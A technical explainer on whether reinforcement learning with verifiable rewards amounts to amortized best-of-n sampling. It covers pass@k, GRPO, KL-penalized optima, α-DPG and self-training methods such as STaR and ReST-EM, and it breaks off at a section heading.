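# Reinforcement learning on language models as amortized best-of-n sampling

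## What does it mean to say that training amortizes best-of-n sampling?

Reinforcement learning is a stage of language model training in which the model generates responses, a scoring procedure rates them, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make highly rated responses more probable. Developers rely on it for mathematics, programming and other work where a computer can check the result. Researchers disagree about what it adds. One account compares it with best-of-n sampling, a much simpler procedure that generates n responses to the same question and keeps the one with the best score, without changing the model. On this account, reinforcement learning trains the model to produce at the first attempt what it could already have found by trying many times. The training "amortizes" the search, meaning that the developer does the searching in advance, during training, so that the user doesn't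 have to repeat it for every question.

### Sampling many times and keeping the best

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each position, the network computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software draws one, appends it to the text and repeats the step. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of the tokens drawn. A model therefore defines, for each prompt x, a probability distribution π(y | x) over complete responses y, which reinforcement learning researchers call the policy. Asking the same question twice draws two responses from this distribution, and one may be right and the other wrong. "Base model" here means the model before the reinforcement learning under discussion, regardless of any earlier training.

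A verifier is any procedure that scores a response. In mathematics it can compare the final answer with a known one, and in programming it can run the code against unit tests. Such verifiers usually return 1 for correct and 0 for incorrect. Where no such check exists, developers often use a reward model, a second neural network that predicts how much people would like the response. *Variational Best-of-N Alignment* (Amini, Vieira and colleagues, 2024) describes best-of-n with a reward model as a popular and effective way to fit a model's output to human preferences, but notes that drawing n responses per question cuts the system's throughput by a factor of n.

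How much the extra draws buy depends on how often the model succeeds. Suppose it solves a given problem with probability p on each attempt, independently. All n attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^n, so at least one succeeds with probability

1 − (1 − p)^n.

*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) includes three programming problems that the model Codex solved with probabilities of 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005 per attempt. Ten attempts raise the chance of solving the second problem to about 0.84, but the third only to about 0.05. With a hundred attempts, the second is almost certain to be solved, while the third has a 0.39 chance and needs about 600 attempts to reach 0.95. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n attempts grows almost in proportion to n while n is small compared with 1/p, then levels off.

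Researchers average this quantity over a set of problems and call the result pass@k, with k for the number of samples. Pass@1 is ordinary single-attempt accuracy. To estimate pass@k one might measure p on a handful of samples and put the result into the formula, but Chen and colleagues showed that this gives a biased answer. Their estimator, now the standard one, draws N samples for a problem (they used 200), counts the s correct ones, and computes

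1 − C(N − s, k) / C(N, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items out of a. The fraction is the share of all possible sets of k samples that contain no correct one. Take four samples, one of them correct, and k = 2. There are six possible pairs, three of which miss the correct sample, so the estimate is 1 − 3/6 = 0.5. The naive method puts p at 0.25 and arrives at 1 − 0.75² = 0.44. It comes out too low on average because (1 − p)^k is a convex function of p, so that errors in the measured p do not cancel.

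Pass@k is an average over problems, so it hides how p varies among them. Codex solved 28.8% of 164 problems with one sample and 70.2% with a hundred; if every problem had p = 0.288, a hundred samples would have solved practically all of them. The shortfall comes from problems on which p is tiny or zero, and we cannot determine which from sampling alone. If n attempts all fail, they only place an upper bound on p, which shrinks roughly as 1/n, as *The Invisible Leash* (2025) points out. At 95% confidence the bound is about 3/n, so a thousand straight failures are still compatible with a success rate of 0.3%.

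Pass@k also presupposes a perfect verifier. Chen and colleagues describe it as the result of best-of-k when an oracle picks the sample. To see what happens without an oracle, they tested a version of Codex further trained on standalone functions. It solved 37.7% of the problems with a single sample, and 77.5% when unit tests chose among a hundred. Choosing among a hundred by the model's own average log-probability per token solved only 44.5%, so most of the benefit of repeated sampling came from the tests.

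### From search to training

Outcome-reward training also uses samples and a verifier, and its reward depends only on the final result. When the verifier is an automatic correctness check, the method is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). *The Flexibility Trap* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a common algorithm for it, group relative policy optimization (GRPO). For each prompt, the current model generates a group of responses, called rollouts, and the verifier scores them. The algorithm subtracts the group's mean score from each score and divides by the group's standard deviation, which gives each rollout an "advantage". In a group of eight with two correct rollouts, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so a correct rollout gets an advantage of about +1.73 and a wrong one about −0.58. The algorithm then adjusts the network's weights to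 make the tokens of correct rollouts more probable and those of wrong ones less probable, while limiting the size of each step and penalizing drift from a reference model. The cycle then repeats with the updated model.

If all rollouts in a group fail, every score equals the mean and the group doesn't show which responses to favor. Training can therefore learn from a group only if at least one rollout succeeds, and the best-of-n formula gives the probability of that. On the Codex problem with p = 0.005, a group of 16 contains a correct rollout less than 8% of the time.

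*Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026) takes the word "amortization" from the cognitive scientists Gershman and Goodman, who wrote in 2014 of amortized inference, which means doing a hard computation once and reusing the result instead of repeating the work each time. In the same vocabulary, computation at the time of use is un-amortized inference. In Bayesian statistics, the term refers more narrowly to training a network to approximate a probability distribution that would take too much computation to calculate directly. Amortizing best-of-n is close to this narrower sense, because the search itself defines a distribution that training can aim at. With a correct-or-incorrect verifier and many samples, that distribution is the base model restricted to the responses that the verifier accepts. Huang, Block and colleagues (2024) use the word this way in *Self-Improvement in Language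 Models*. They draw N responses per prompt, keep the one with the highest score, fine-tune the model on the kept responses, and describe the whole procedure as amortizing best-of-N sampling.

### When the training pays for itself

Let training cost T and let one sample cost c. Without training, each query costs nc; with it, if a single sample is now as good as the best of n, each query costs c. The saving is (n − 1)c per query, and the training has paid for itself after

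T / ((n − 1)c)

queries. With T = $10,000, c = one cent and n = 16, that is about 67,000 queries. With n = 64 it is about 16,000.

The training compute T covers both sampling and weight updates. If the run goes once through P prompts and draws n rollouts for each, sampling takes Pnc, which is recovered after Pn/(n − 1) queries, only slightly more than P when n is large. A real run usually goes through its prompts several times and also spends compute on updating the weights, so the true break-even point is some multiple of P, but a service with millions of users passes it quickly. *Sample-Efficient In-Context Adaptation via Sleep* (2026) makes the general point that training compute is worth more when demand for the finished model is large. Its example is the pretraining of Qwen2-0.5B, a small model whose developers trained it on 12 trillion tokens, about 1,200 times the amount that would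 have been optimal for the training budget alone.

*ML-Agent* (2025) reports a calculation of this form for a 7-billion-parameter model that carries out machine-learning tasks. Preparing the model cost $322.81, of which $214.47 went to collecting example runs from another model, $79.20 to supervised fine-tuning and $29.14 to reinforcement learning. Dividing the total by the saving per run gave break-even points between 1,518 and 4,262 runs. The savings were relative to larger prompted models, so the example illustrates the arithmetic but does not give a break-even point for best-of-n sampling.

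The break-even formula makes several assumptions. If a single sample from the trained model only matches the best of m < n samples, m replaces n in the denominator. If training makes responses longer, c rises. If checking each response costs v, a user who stops verifying saves another nv per query. The largest assumption is that the user could run best-of-n with a perfect verifier instead. That requires an answer key, which the verifier has during training but a person with a new question usually lacks. The formula also leaves out any benefit that the trained model carries over from checked questions to unchecked ones, and experiments are needed to show whether there is any.

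### Three claims under one name

People who say that reinforcement learning "only" amortizes sampling may mean any of three things:

- The shared-target claim: given unlimited data and a perfect optimizer, outcome-reward training and best-of-n would end at the same distribution, or nearly so.
- The mostly-search claim: what current training runs gain is for the most part what sampling the base model many times would have found.
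- The ceiling claim: training of this kind can never lead a model to solve what its base model does not already solve in some of its samples.

The claim that training and best-of-n sampling share a target rests on a mathematical result. Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch (2024), in *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling*, showed that the best-of-n distribution is essentially the one that reinforcement learning from human feedback would learn under a particular order-preserving transformation of the reward. The proof describes the optimum, but an actual run takes a limited number of steps on a limited number of prompts. It also changes weights that all prompts share, so practice on one problem alters the model's behavior on others. The model may end up well short of best-of-n on some problems and, because of the shared weights, past it on others, and the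 proof doesn't establish which happens more often.

The mostly-search claim needs measurements of real runs, but no number of agreeing measurements can establish "never", because the next run may be longer or use different tasks. The ceiling claim also needs a stated sampling budget. A standard network gives every token a probability above zero, so unrestricted sampling would eventually produce every response, including every correct one, making the claim trivially true. Qu (2026) observes in *Primitives and Paths* that finite sampling cannot distinguish a response of probability zero from one of very small probability, and instead uses "effective" support, which depends on whether successful responses turn up often enough for a feasible budget of samples. With a stated budget, say 1,000 samples, one sound counterexample can refute the ceiling claim.

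A calculation from an online forum discussion shows how much the last two claims can differ. Suppose a task has 20 steps and the base model gets each step right half the time. It completes the task about once in a million attempts, which is more attempts than anyone would sample. If training on shorter tasks raises the success rate on each step to 99%, the model completes the long task 82% of the time, even though a few samples could have matched the improvement on any single step.

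The data-processing inequality does not establish the ceiling claim for models trained with an external verifier. Huang and colleagues start from this inequality, which implies that self-training cannot create information the model does not already contain, but they study models that score their own output. An external verifier adds up to one bit of information for every rollout it marks right or wrong, and a model can learn from that information without violating the inequality.

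### Who holds the view, and the rival reading

In 2024, Amini and colleagues and Huang and colleagues proposed deliberately training models toward best-of-n. The view that ordinary reinforcement learning also does this gained most of its following from *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025), in which Yue and colleagues compared trained and base models by pass@k and concluded that the base model bounds the trained model's reasoning. Forum readers immediately disagreed about the study's implications. Some took it to mean that such training helps at most as much as drawing a few hundred samples per question from the base model, which would make it poorly suited to open-ended improvement, while others countered with arithmetic about long tasks.

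By 2026 researchers had begun to build on the view as well as argue for it. Ni and colleagues assume the ceiling claim. They treat the base model's pass@k as effectively an upper bound on what reinforcement learning can reach, and use it to choose between two orders of generating text. *MEMENTO* (2026) relies on the weaker mostly-search claim. Fine-tuning models to compress their own working notes had lowered their accuracy somewhat, but a majority vote over two or three samples recovered the loss. The researchers inferred that the models could still produce the correct answers and that reinforcement learning should make those answers more likely. After reinforcement learning, single-sample accuracy rose.

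*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioners' report, states the claim most bluntly, under the heading "RL Sharpens. It Does Not Expand". After 200 training steps, Qwen3-14B's pass@1 had risen by 2.1 percentage points, but its pass@64 had fallen from 0.667 to 0.633. This is weak evidence for such a general claim. The pass@64 figures equal 20/30 and 19/30, so if the test had thirty problems, a common size for competition mathematics, a single problem would account for the drop.

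The rival reading is that reinforcement learning can build abilities that the base model lacks. *KARL* (2026), on agents that search for information, argues that new ability should improve results at every number of samples, while mere sharpening should help most at small numbers. It also reports that the trained model solved prompts of a kind excluded from training because the starting model had failed all 16 attempts. Sixteen failures are weak evidence of inability, because a model with a success probability of p = 0.005 per attempt would fail 16 times in a row 92% of the time. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026) uses a harder test, with artificial problems whose solutions the researchers could inspect. On the hardest problems, complete solutions were practically out of the base model's reach even with 1,024 samples, but the trained model found them reliably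 within 16.

On one category of tasks, *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) reports the opposite of what amortization predicts. The trained agent did slightly worse than the base agent on a single attempt (0.335 against 0.363), overtook it at about four attempts, and led by four points at 64 attempts.

Qu argues that the answer to the dispute depends on the state of the base model. Training amplifies complete solutions that already appear in the model's samples. If the model can perform each component skill but rarely combines them, training may produce the combination, provided that it appears at least occasionally. If the skills themselves are missing, reinforcement learning has little to reinforce. In Qu's experiments on three small models, some checkpoints performed every component reliably but failed to improve because no complete solution ever appeared during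 training. After a modest amount of supervised practice at combining the components, enough for complete solutions to appear occasionally, the same kind of training produced substantial gains.

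## Do outcome-reward training and best-of-n aim at the same distribution?

For a single prompt and a verifier that only distinguishes right from wrong, they do, and a few lines of algebra prove it. Write π₀(y) for the probability that the base model gives response y, and let p be the total probability of the responses that the verifier accepts. Delete every rejected response and rescale the rest to sum to 1. The result is the filtered model, which gives each accepted response the probability

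π₀(y) / p

and each rejected response zero. If the base model produces one correct solution three times as often as another, so does the filtered model. Deleting the accepted responses instead leaves the base model's distribution over wrong answers. The base model is a mixture of these two distributions, with weight p on the filtered model and 1 − p on the wrong answers.

### One prompt

Suppose that best-of-n returns the first response that the verifier accepts. Drawing from the base model until the verifier accepts something is a standard way to sample from the filtered model, so the returned response follows that distribution. (A random choice among the accepted responses has the same effect, but a rule that preferred, say, the shortest correct answer would not.) If all n draws fail, the procedure returns a wrong answer with the base model's usual frequencies. Best-of-n is therefore a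 mixture of the same two distributions, with weight

q = 1 − (1 − p)^n

on the filtered model. Raising n increases that weight and changes nothing else.

Outcome-reward training usually maximizes the average reward minus a penalty for drifting from the base model. The penalty uses the KL divergence, KL(π ‖ π₀), which is the average of log(π(y)/π₀(y)) over responses drawn from the trained policy π. It is zero when the two distributions are identical, and with natural logarithms its unit is the nat. If v(y) is 1 for correct responses and 0 for wrong ones, and β sets the strength of the penalty, the objective is

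average of v(y) − β KL(π ‖ π₀).

*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) gives the standard solution, an exponential tilt, which multiplies each base probability by e^(v(y)/β) and divides the results by their sum Z. The objective equals β log Z − β KL(π ‖ tilt). Only the KL term depends on π, and it is zero exactly when π is the tilt, so the tilt is the unique optimum.

With a right-or-wrong verifier, the tilt multiplies every correct response by e^(1/β) and every wrong one by 1. Relative probabilities among correct responses stay as they were, and so do those among wrong ones. The optimum is thus again a mixture of the filtered model and the base model's wrong answers. Its odds of success are the base model's odds, p/(1 − p), times e^(1/β). In terms of the logit, which is the logarithm of the odds,

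logit q = logit p + 1/β.

So on any one prompt, each n has a β that gives exactly the same distribution. For example, if p = 0.10 and n = 22, all 22 samples fail with probability 0.9^22 ≈ 0.098, so best-of-n succeeds with probability q ≈ 0.90. The odds of success rise from 1/9 to about 9.15, a factor of 82. The logarithm of 82 is about 4.41, so training with β ≈ 1/4.41 ≈ 0.23 has the same optimum. As n grows, or as β shrinks toward zero, q approaches 1 and both procedures converge to the filtered model.

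This proves the exact form of the shared-target claim but does not support the ceiling claim, because the filtered model is always right, however small p was. On a problem with p = one in a billion, the optimum of the penalized objective succeeds 90% of the time once 1/β reaches about 23, whereas best-of-n would need about 2.3 billion samples. The objective itself does not impose a ceiling, although a real training run would never sample a correct response to such a problem.

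### Many prompts

A training run normally applies one β to all its prompts, and a user of best-of-n normally applies one n. If the two procedures match on prompts with p = 0.10, they part everywhere else:

| Base success rate p | Best-of-22 | Training optimum, 1/β = 4.41 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| 0.01 | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 0.30 | 0.9996 | 0.97 |
| 0.50 | 0.9999998 | 0.99 |

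The tilt multiplies the odds of success by 82 on every prompt. Best-of-22 multiplies them by about 22 when p is tiny, because 22 tries can raise the chance of success at most 22-fold. The factor rises to about 82 at p = 0.10 and about four million at p = 0.50, where each additional try halves the remaining chance of failure. At p = 0.50, the penalized optimum still fails about once in 83 attempts, while best-of-22 fails about once in four million.

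Across three prompts with p = 0.01, 0.10 and 0.50, the training optimum has an average accuracy of 78%, compared with 70% for best-of-22. This comparison favors training, because its optimum also has a higher average KL divergence from the base model (1.27 nats against 0.96). Lowering 1/β to 3.79 makes the divergences equal and reduces the training optimum's average accuracy to 70.6%, less than a percentage point above best-of-22. Best-of-n cannot do better than the training optimum at equal average KL divergence, because using the same β for every prompt gives the highest average accuracy that any policy can reach at that divergence.

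These figures describe the optimum of the plain objective. GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, which in effect gives every prompt its own β. *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real* (Yang, 2026) measured trained models prompt by prompt and found that they do not follow any single curve from p to q. When rewards are graded rather than just right or wrong, the optimum generally does not match best-of-n exactly, even on a single prompt.

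### How far best-of-n moves from the base model

Researchers often compare methods by plotting reward against KL divergence, on the reasoning that a policy close to the base model keeps more of its other abilities. To place best-of-n on such a plot, many papers use the formula

log n − (n − 1)/n,

which gives 2.14 nats for n = 22. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that this is an upper bound on the divergence and in general not its value. For a right-or-wrong verifier, the exact value follows from the mixture. Best-of-n multiplies the probability of every correct response by q/p and that of every wrong one by (1 − q)/(1 − p), so

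KL = q log(q/p) + (1 − q) log((1 − q)/(1 − p)).

At p = 0.10 and n = 22 this comes to 1.76 nats.

The difference grows with n. Beirami and colleagues give the example of a model with two equally likely outputs, one good and one bad. The true divergence never exceeds log 2, about 0.69 nats, while the formula increases without limit. In general, the divergence cannot exceed log(1/p), its value when every wrong answer is filtered out, which is 2.30 nats at p = 0.10. The formula exceeds this bound from n = 27.

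The formula is nearly right when every response has a different reward and each is very improbable. If no response has a probability above δ, the error is at most 2n(n − 1)δ. The formula can therefore work well for long answers scored by a reward model, because any particular long answer is extremely improbable and two answers rarely get the same score. A right-or-wrong verifier breaks the first condition. It gives every correct proof the same score, so selection doesn't favor one over another, and at p = 0.10 the formula is 0.37 nats too high no matter how improbable each proof is. Beirami and colleagues propose a better estimator, which uses the base model's probability of the returned response, but it also assumes different rewards and gives the old formula for very improbable responses. With a right-or-wrong verifier, it is safer to estimate p and use the exact expression, because the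 common formula overstates how far best-of-n moves from the base model.

### Why the penalty matters

Without the KL penalty, the equivalence is no longer guaranteed, because every policy that always answers correctly earns an average reward of 1. The filtered model is one such policy, and a model that prints the same memorized proof every time is another. There are infinitely many more, and the reward alone does not distinguish between them. Dymetman calls this a degeneracy of binary rewards.

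The penalty settles the matter. For any policy π that is always correct,

KL(π ‖ π₀) = KL(π ‖ filtered model) + log(1/p).

The last term is the same for all such policies, so the filtered model is the one closest to the base model. It is the optimum only in the limit as β approaches 0, because at any positive β the optimum still gives some wrong answers, and at β = 0 all correct policies score equally. A developer who wants the filtered model therefore needs a very small but nonzero β.

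Many developers set β to zero, and the result then depends on how training proceeds. In the simplest case, the model has a separate adjustable score for each complete response, and training follows the exact gradient of the average reward. Each step raises a correct response's score in proportion to its current probability, so the more common of two correct responses increases its lead over the rarer one. If it starts out three times as likely, that ratio grows, whereas the filtered model would have preserved it.

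Training cannot directly minimize the reverse KL, KL(π ‖ filtered model), because it is infinite for any policy that gives a wrong answer a positive probability, as every standard language model does. The forward KL, KL(filtered model ‖ π), is finite. The two lead to different behavior when the network cannot match its target exactly. The reverse KL penalizes a policy heavily for producing answers the target excludes but only mildly for omitting some of those it includes, whereas the forward KL penalizes such omissions heavily.

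### When the network cannot represent the target

There is reason to doubt that a network can match the filtered model. To reproduce it token by token, the network has to multiply the base model's probability for each next token by

(chance of eventual acceptance after the token) / (chance of eventual acceptance before it).

Suppose the base model opens a proof in one of two ways, equally often, and succeeds 18% of the time after one opening and 2% after the other. It then succeeds 10% of the time overall, and the filtered model must choose the better opening with probability 0.9. A network can easily recite one memorized correct answer, but to match the filtered model it must estimate these chances of success at every token of every response. Dymetman cites proofs that for some base models and simple verifiers, no token-by-token model can do this.

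He illustrates what the penalized objective then favors with a toy case of five possible responses. The base model gives them probabilities of 0.10, 0.22, 0.18, 0.25 and 0.25, and the verifier accepts the first three, so the filtered model is (0.20, 0.44, 0.36, 0, 0). One candidate policy follows the filtered model 93% of the time and gives wrong answers otherwise. A second policy, (0.05, 0.05, 0.88, 0.01, 0.01), usually gives the same correct response. Total variation distance is the share of probability one would have to move to turn one distribution into another. By this measure, the first policy is only 0.07 from the filtered model and the second is 0.54 from it, but the second is correct more often, 98% of the time.

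Of two policies, the more accurate one scores higher on the objective unless β times its extra KL divergence exceeds its gain in accuracy. The rival's accuracy is 0.05 higher than the near-copy's and its divergence is 0.78 nats greater, so it scores higher once 1/β exceeds about 16. Once 1/β exceeds about 27, even a policy that always gives the base model's least likely correct response scores higher than the near-copy. The filtered model would score higher than all of these policies at such settings, but a network that cannot represent it cannot learn it.

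Dymetman also trained a small model in which such a failure could occur. Responses were sequences of three tokens from a vocabulary of three, and the verifier accepted the nine of 27 sequences whose first and last tokens matched. The base model succeeded about 35% of the time. The trained model could use only the middle token to choose the last one, so it could not check the rule directly. At 1/β = 5, it put 97% of its probability on the three sequences that repeat a single token throughout. At 1/β = 10, it put 97% on just one of them. The filtered model gives the six correct sequences outside those three about 49% in total. Eight randomly generated base models produced the same pattern.

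The narrowing in this experiment has two causes. A model that chooses its last token without access to its first can be right every time only if each middle token goes with one particular first token, which allows at most three sequences. The model's limits therefore force the narrowing from nine sequences to three. The further narrowing to one must have happened because the optimizer became stuck. Choosing at random among the three repeated sequences is just as accurate and stays closer to the base model, so it scores better on the objective at every positive β. Dymetman saw the same kind of failure in a model that could represent the filtered model, and found that starting from a solution for a moderate β made it much milder.

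In the experiment, preserving variety also meant lower accuracy. The restricted model closest to the filtered model by forward KL was right only 39% of the time, barely more often than the base model. Dymetman describes the collapse as a tendency and does not claim a theorem. A network with billions of parameters is far less constrained than his toy model, and it is still unclear how much of the lost variety in real models comes from the network's limits and how much from the optimizer.

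### Training toward the filtered model directly

In *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2025) tried making the filtered model the explicit target. Their method, α-DPG, uses a family of divergences that ranges from the forward KL at α = 0 to the reverse KL at α = 1.

In each training step the current model generates responses and the verifier checks them. A wrong response gets a score of −1. A correct one gets

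(f(y)/π(y))^(1 − α) − 1,

where f(y) is its probability under the filtered model and π(y) its probability under the current model. The researchers cap this score at 10 because training was otherwise unstable at low α. Computing f(y) requires the base model's success rate on the prompt, which they estimate from as few as four rollouts. With α = 0.25, a correct response that the current model produces four times too rarely scores about +1.8, and one that it produces four times too often scores about −0.6. With α = 0.999, both score almost exactly 0, so the method distinguishes little besides right and wrong and behaves like ordinary outcome-reward training.

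Kruszewski and colleagues tested it on theorem proving in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. They started from DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-SFT, a 7-billion-parameter model, and trained it with each method for 200 steps. They used 10,000 problems known to be solvable and held back 200 of them for testing.

| Policy | pass@1 (%) | pass@256 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 55.3 | 86.5 |
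| GRPO, no KL penalty | 70.0 | 81.0 |
| GRPO, β = 0.1 | 60.7 | 87.0 |
| GRPO with a bonus for unlikely proofs | 67.7 | 86.0 |
| α-DPG, α = 0.25 | 62.0 | 88.5 |
| α-DPG, α = 0.9 | 67.0 | 86.0 |
| α-DPG, α = 0.999 | 71.7 | 81.5 |

Low values of α preserve coverage and high values favor single-attempt accuracy, as the theory predicts. With 256 samples per problem, GRPO without a penalty solved 162 of the 200 problems at least once, compared with 173 for the base model and 177 for α-DPG at α = 0.25. On one problem that the researchers examined closely, GRPO produced the same proof all 16 times.

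The advantage over existing methods is less clear. Solving four more problems than the base model could easily be luck. At α = 0.9, the method does about as well as GRPO with a bonus for unlikely proofs. The most attractive setting is α = 0.96, which matches GRPO's single-attempt accuracy to within half a point and solves ten more problems in 256 attempts. But at α = 0.97 that gain falls to one problem, which suggests that chance plays a large part in differences of this size. The researchers note that they tested only one kind of task and one base model.

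None of the 20 trained models came near the filtered model. The best reached 72.2% on the test set, while the filtered model would solve every problem that the base model ever solves, at least 86.5% of the set, on the first attempt. Taken at face value, the optimum for a penalty of β = 0.1 would raise a problem's success rate from 1% to more than 99%, but the run with that penalty raised average accuracy by only about five points. A shortfall is unsurprising, because the test problems were new to the models and training passed through its problem set fewer than three times. Still, a shared optimum predicts poorly where a run of this length will end up.

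Kruszewski and colleagues conclude that outcome-reward training reweights what the base model already does and creates no fundamentally new capabilities. Their math establishes this for the target distribution, which contains only responses the base model could in principle produce, but not for actual training runs, where all prompts share weights.

At α = 0, a simple variant of their method draws all its samples from the base model and none from the model in training. Minimizing the forward KL then amounts to fine-tuning on the responses that the verifier accepts.

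## How do expert iteration and self-taught reasoning turn many attempts into one?

Fine-tuning on accepted responses is the most direct way to amortize best-of-n. The developer samples many responses, trains the model on those that a verifier accepts, and repeats the cycle with the improved model. Researchers applied this loop to board games before they applied it to language models, and the board game work used a stronger form of search than best-of-n.

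### Tree search as the expert

*Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (Anthony, Tian and Barber, 2017) named the loop expert iteration. The "apprentice" is a neural network that picks a move immediately, and the "expert" is a tree search that simulates thousands of continuations from a position before picking one. In each round, the apprentice plays against itself to produce positions, the expert searches from each one, and a new apprentice learns to predict the search results. The new apprentice then guides the next round's searches toward promising moves, so the expert improves as well.

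They tested it on Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. The first expert ran 10,000 simulations per move. After training on 400,000 of its moves, an apprentice playing without search won 87 of 162 games against it, so the network had amortized nearly all of that search. A search guided by this apprentice then won 97% of its games against the unguided search, whereas an unguided search with twice as many simulations won only 56%. After more rounds, the system beat MoHex 1.0, a former champion program, in 75% of games. AlphaGo Zero, developed independently, used the same loop to master Go.

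Unlike best-of-n, tree search evaluates individual moves and shifts its effort toward the better ones, so it can find sequences that independent sampling would almost never produce. A procedure that samples complete answers and checks only the final result is a weaker expert.

### Sampling in place of tree search

Three early methods for language models use this weaker expert. *STaR* (Zelikman, Wu et al., 2022) introduced the Self-Taught Reasoner, which learns from its own written reasoning. *Scaling Relationship on Learning Mathematical Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Yuan, Yuan et al., 2023) studied a single-round version, rejection-sampling fine-tuning. *Beyond Human Data* (Singh, Co-Reyes et al., 2023) returned to several rounds with a method called ReST-EM.

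| Method | Attempts per problem | Responses kept | Model that each round trains |
|---|---|---|---|
| STaR | 1, always taking the most probable token | Every correct one, plus correct ones written with a hint | The original model |
| Rejection-sampling fine-tuning | 100 | One for each distinct list of equations, plus the human solutions | The original model, once |
| ReST-EM | 32 in mathematics, 64 in programming | At most 10 correct ones per problem | The original model |

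All three methods train the original model, so in STaR and ReST-EM the improved model only supplies data for the next round. This limits drift. When Singh and colleagues instead kept training the previous round's model, it did about as well on the kind of programming task it had practiced, but clearly worse on a different set of programming problems. Other versions do resume from the last round's weights. *B-STaR* (2024) calls this iterative fine-tuning, or online fine-tuning if the optimizer's internal state and learning-rate schedule also carry over.

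The reported gains were large for their time. STaR raised the accuracy of GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, from 36.6% to 72.5% on multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge, and from 3.1% to 10.7% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems. Rejection-sampling fine-tuning raised LLaMA-7B from 35.9% to 41.7% on GSM8K. Three rounds of ReST-EM brought Google's PaLM 2-L to 41.9% on MATH, a set of competition math problems.

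These numbers are now out of date. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* (Zhu, Xia and colleagues, 2025) reported about 94% on MATH for a model with only 4 billion parameters. After OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1, researchers turned to reinforcement learning that samples and updates continuously, often with GRPO, and the older methods now serve as baselines. *EpiCaR* (2026) compares against STaR and finds that when STaR improves accuracy, it often makes calibration much worse, meaning that the model's confidence matches its accuracy less well.

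In one of the early results, a round of training captured less than half of the gain from majority voting, which doesn't need a verifier. Before rejection-sampling fine-tuning, LLaMA-7B scored 35.9% with one attempt and 48.7% with a majority vote over 100. Afterwards it scored 41.7% with one attempt.

### What repetition could achieve

In principle, repeating the loop is extremely powerful. Suppose that a round of training makes the model match best-of-n exactly. Its failure rate on a problem falls from 1 − p to (1 − p)^n. The next round draws n samples from the improved model and raises the failure rate to the nth power again, so after t rounds it is

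(1 − p)^(n^t).

With p = 0.02 and n = 8, the success rate rises to about 0.15 after one round, 0.73 after two and 0.99997 after three. Three rounds match best-of-512, although each round draws only eight samples at a time.

The calculation assumes that the model learns the whole best-of-8 distribution in each round, but eight samples provide only one draw from it. In the first round, that draw is wrong 85% of the time. A real run would have to repeat the draw many times or learn from similar problems, so the saving depends on how well the model generalizes.

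It also assumes that the model imitates best-of-n even when all n samples fail. The methods in the table discard failures, so their ideal target is even higher. Singh and colleagues derive ReST-EM from expectation-maximization, a general statistical method that alternates between constructing a target distribution and fitting a model to it. With a right-or-wrong verifier, the target is the current model with its failures filtered out. A network that fitted this target exactly would never fail after the first round on any problem with p above zero, so further rounds are useful only because the fit is poor.

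### Why real rounds gain less

Singh and colleagues tested whether gains compound over repeated rounds. They trained PaLM 2-L once on three times as many solutions per MATH problem and compared it with the model from three ordinary rounds. In the idealized calculation, tripling the samples gives best-of-96, while three rounds with n = 32 give best-of-32,768. The three rounds reached 41.9%, only 1.6 points above the 40.3% from the single large round.

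A problem with no correct sample contributes nothing, because the filter leaves no response to train on. If each sample has a 0.02 probability of being correct, drawing another eight will probably fail as well. After 36 rounds without hints, STaR was still learning from only a quarter of the GSM8K training problems. The same limitation appears in *Reasoning Reranking with Semantic IDs as the Sole Item Representation* (2026), which describes a model that reorders lists of recommended items. Eight samples for each of 6,000 prompts yielded an acceptable response for only 1,940 prompts, and fine-tuning on those responses did not improve the 1.7-billion-parameter version on development data at any checkpoint.

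Easy problems, by contrast, fill the training set with near-duplicates. With 32 samples, a problem with p = 0.9 yields about 29 correct responses and one with p = 0.1 yields about three. ReST-EM's limit of ten correct responses per problem reduces this imbalance from about nine to one to about three to one. Yuan and colleagues found that the variety of correct solutions matters more than their number. Their 33-billion-parameter model produced more correct solutions per question than their 7-billion-parameter model (89 versus 53) but fewer distinct ones (2.8 versus 5.3), and rejection-sampling fine-tuning did not help the larger model.

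Repeated training on the same problems can also lead to memorization. When Singh and colleagues trained on 2,342 programming problems, accuracy on those problems kept rising, but test accuracy fell in the second round. More varied sampling doesn't necessarily solve this. When Zelikman and colleagues sampled more randomly, they got more correct answers with wrong reasoning, and training on those made the model worse.

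Practice on other problems may let a model solve one that contributed nothing to its training. In Zelikman and colleagues' experiments on addition without hints, the model added numbers of a given length poorly until it had learned to add numbers one digit shorter. Independent sampling on the longer problem would not have produced that improvement.

### Showing the model the answer

STaR has another way to deal with unsolved problems, which Zelikman and colleagues call rationalization. They show the model the correct answer as a hint and ask for reasoning that leads to it. If the response ends in the right answer, they remove the hint from the prompt and train the model on the reasoning as if it had found it without help.

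Rationalization goes beyond best-of-n, because the response comes from a different prompt and may be very improbable without the hint. If the hint made the model sample from exactly the filtered model, this difference would disappear, and rationalization would give the result of an arbitrarily long search from a single sample. But a model that has seen the answer may write reasoning it would never have used to find that answer, or invent a justification.

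Rationalization raised accuracy on the everyday-knowledge questions from 68.8% to 72.5%. On GSM8K, it supplied only 0.5% of the training problems, and accuracy rose from 10.1% to 10.7%. Singh and colleagues left rationalization out of ReST-EM because, in their preliminary experiments, it greatly increased the number of solutions with correct answers but incorrect reasoning.

### The policy gradient as filtered fine-tuning

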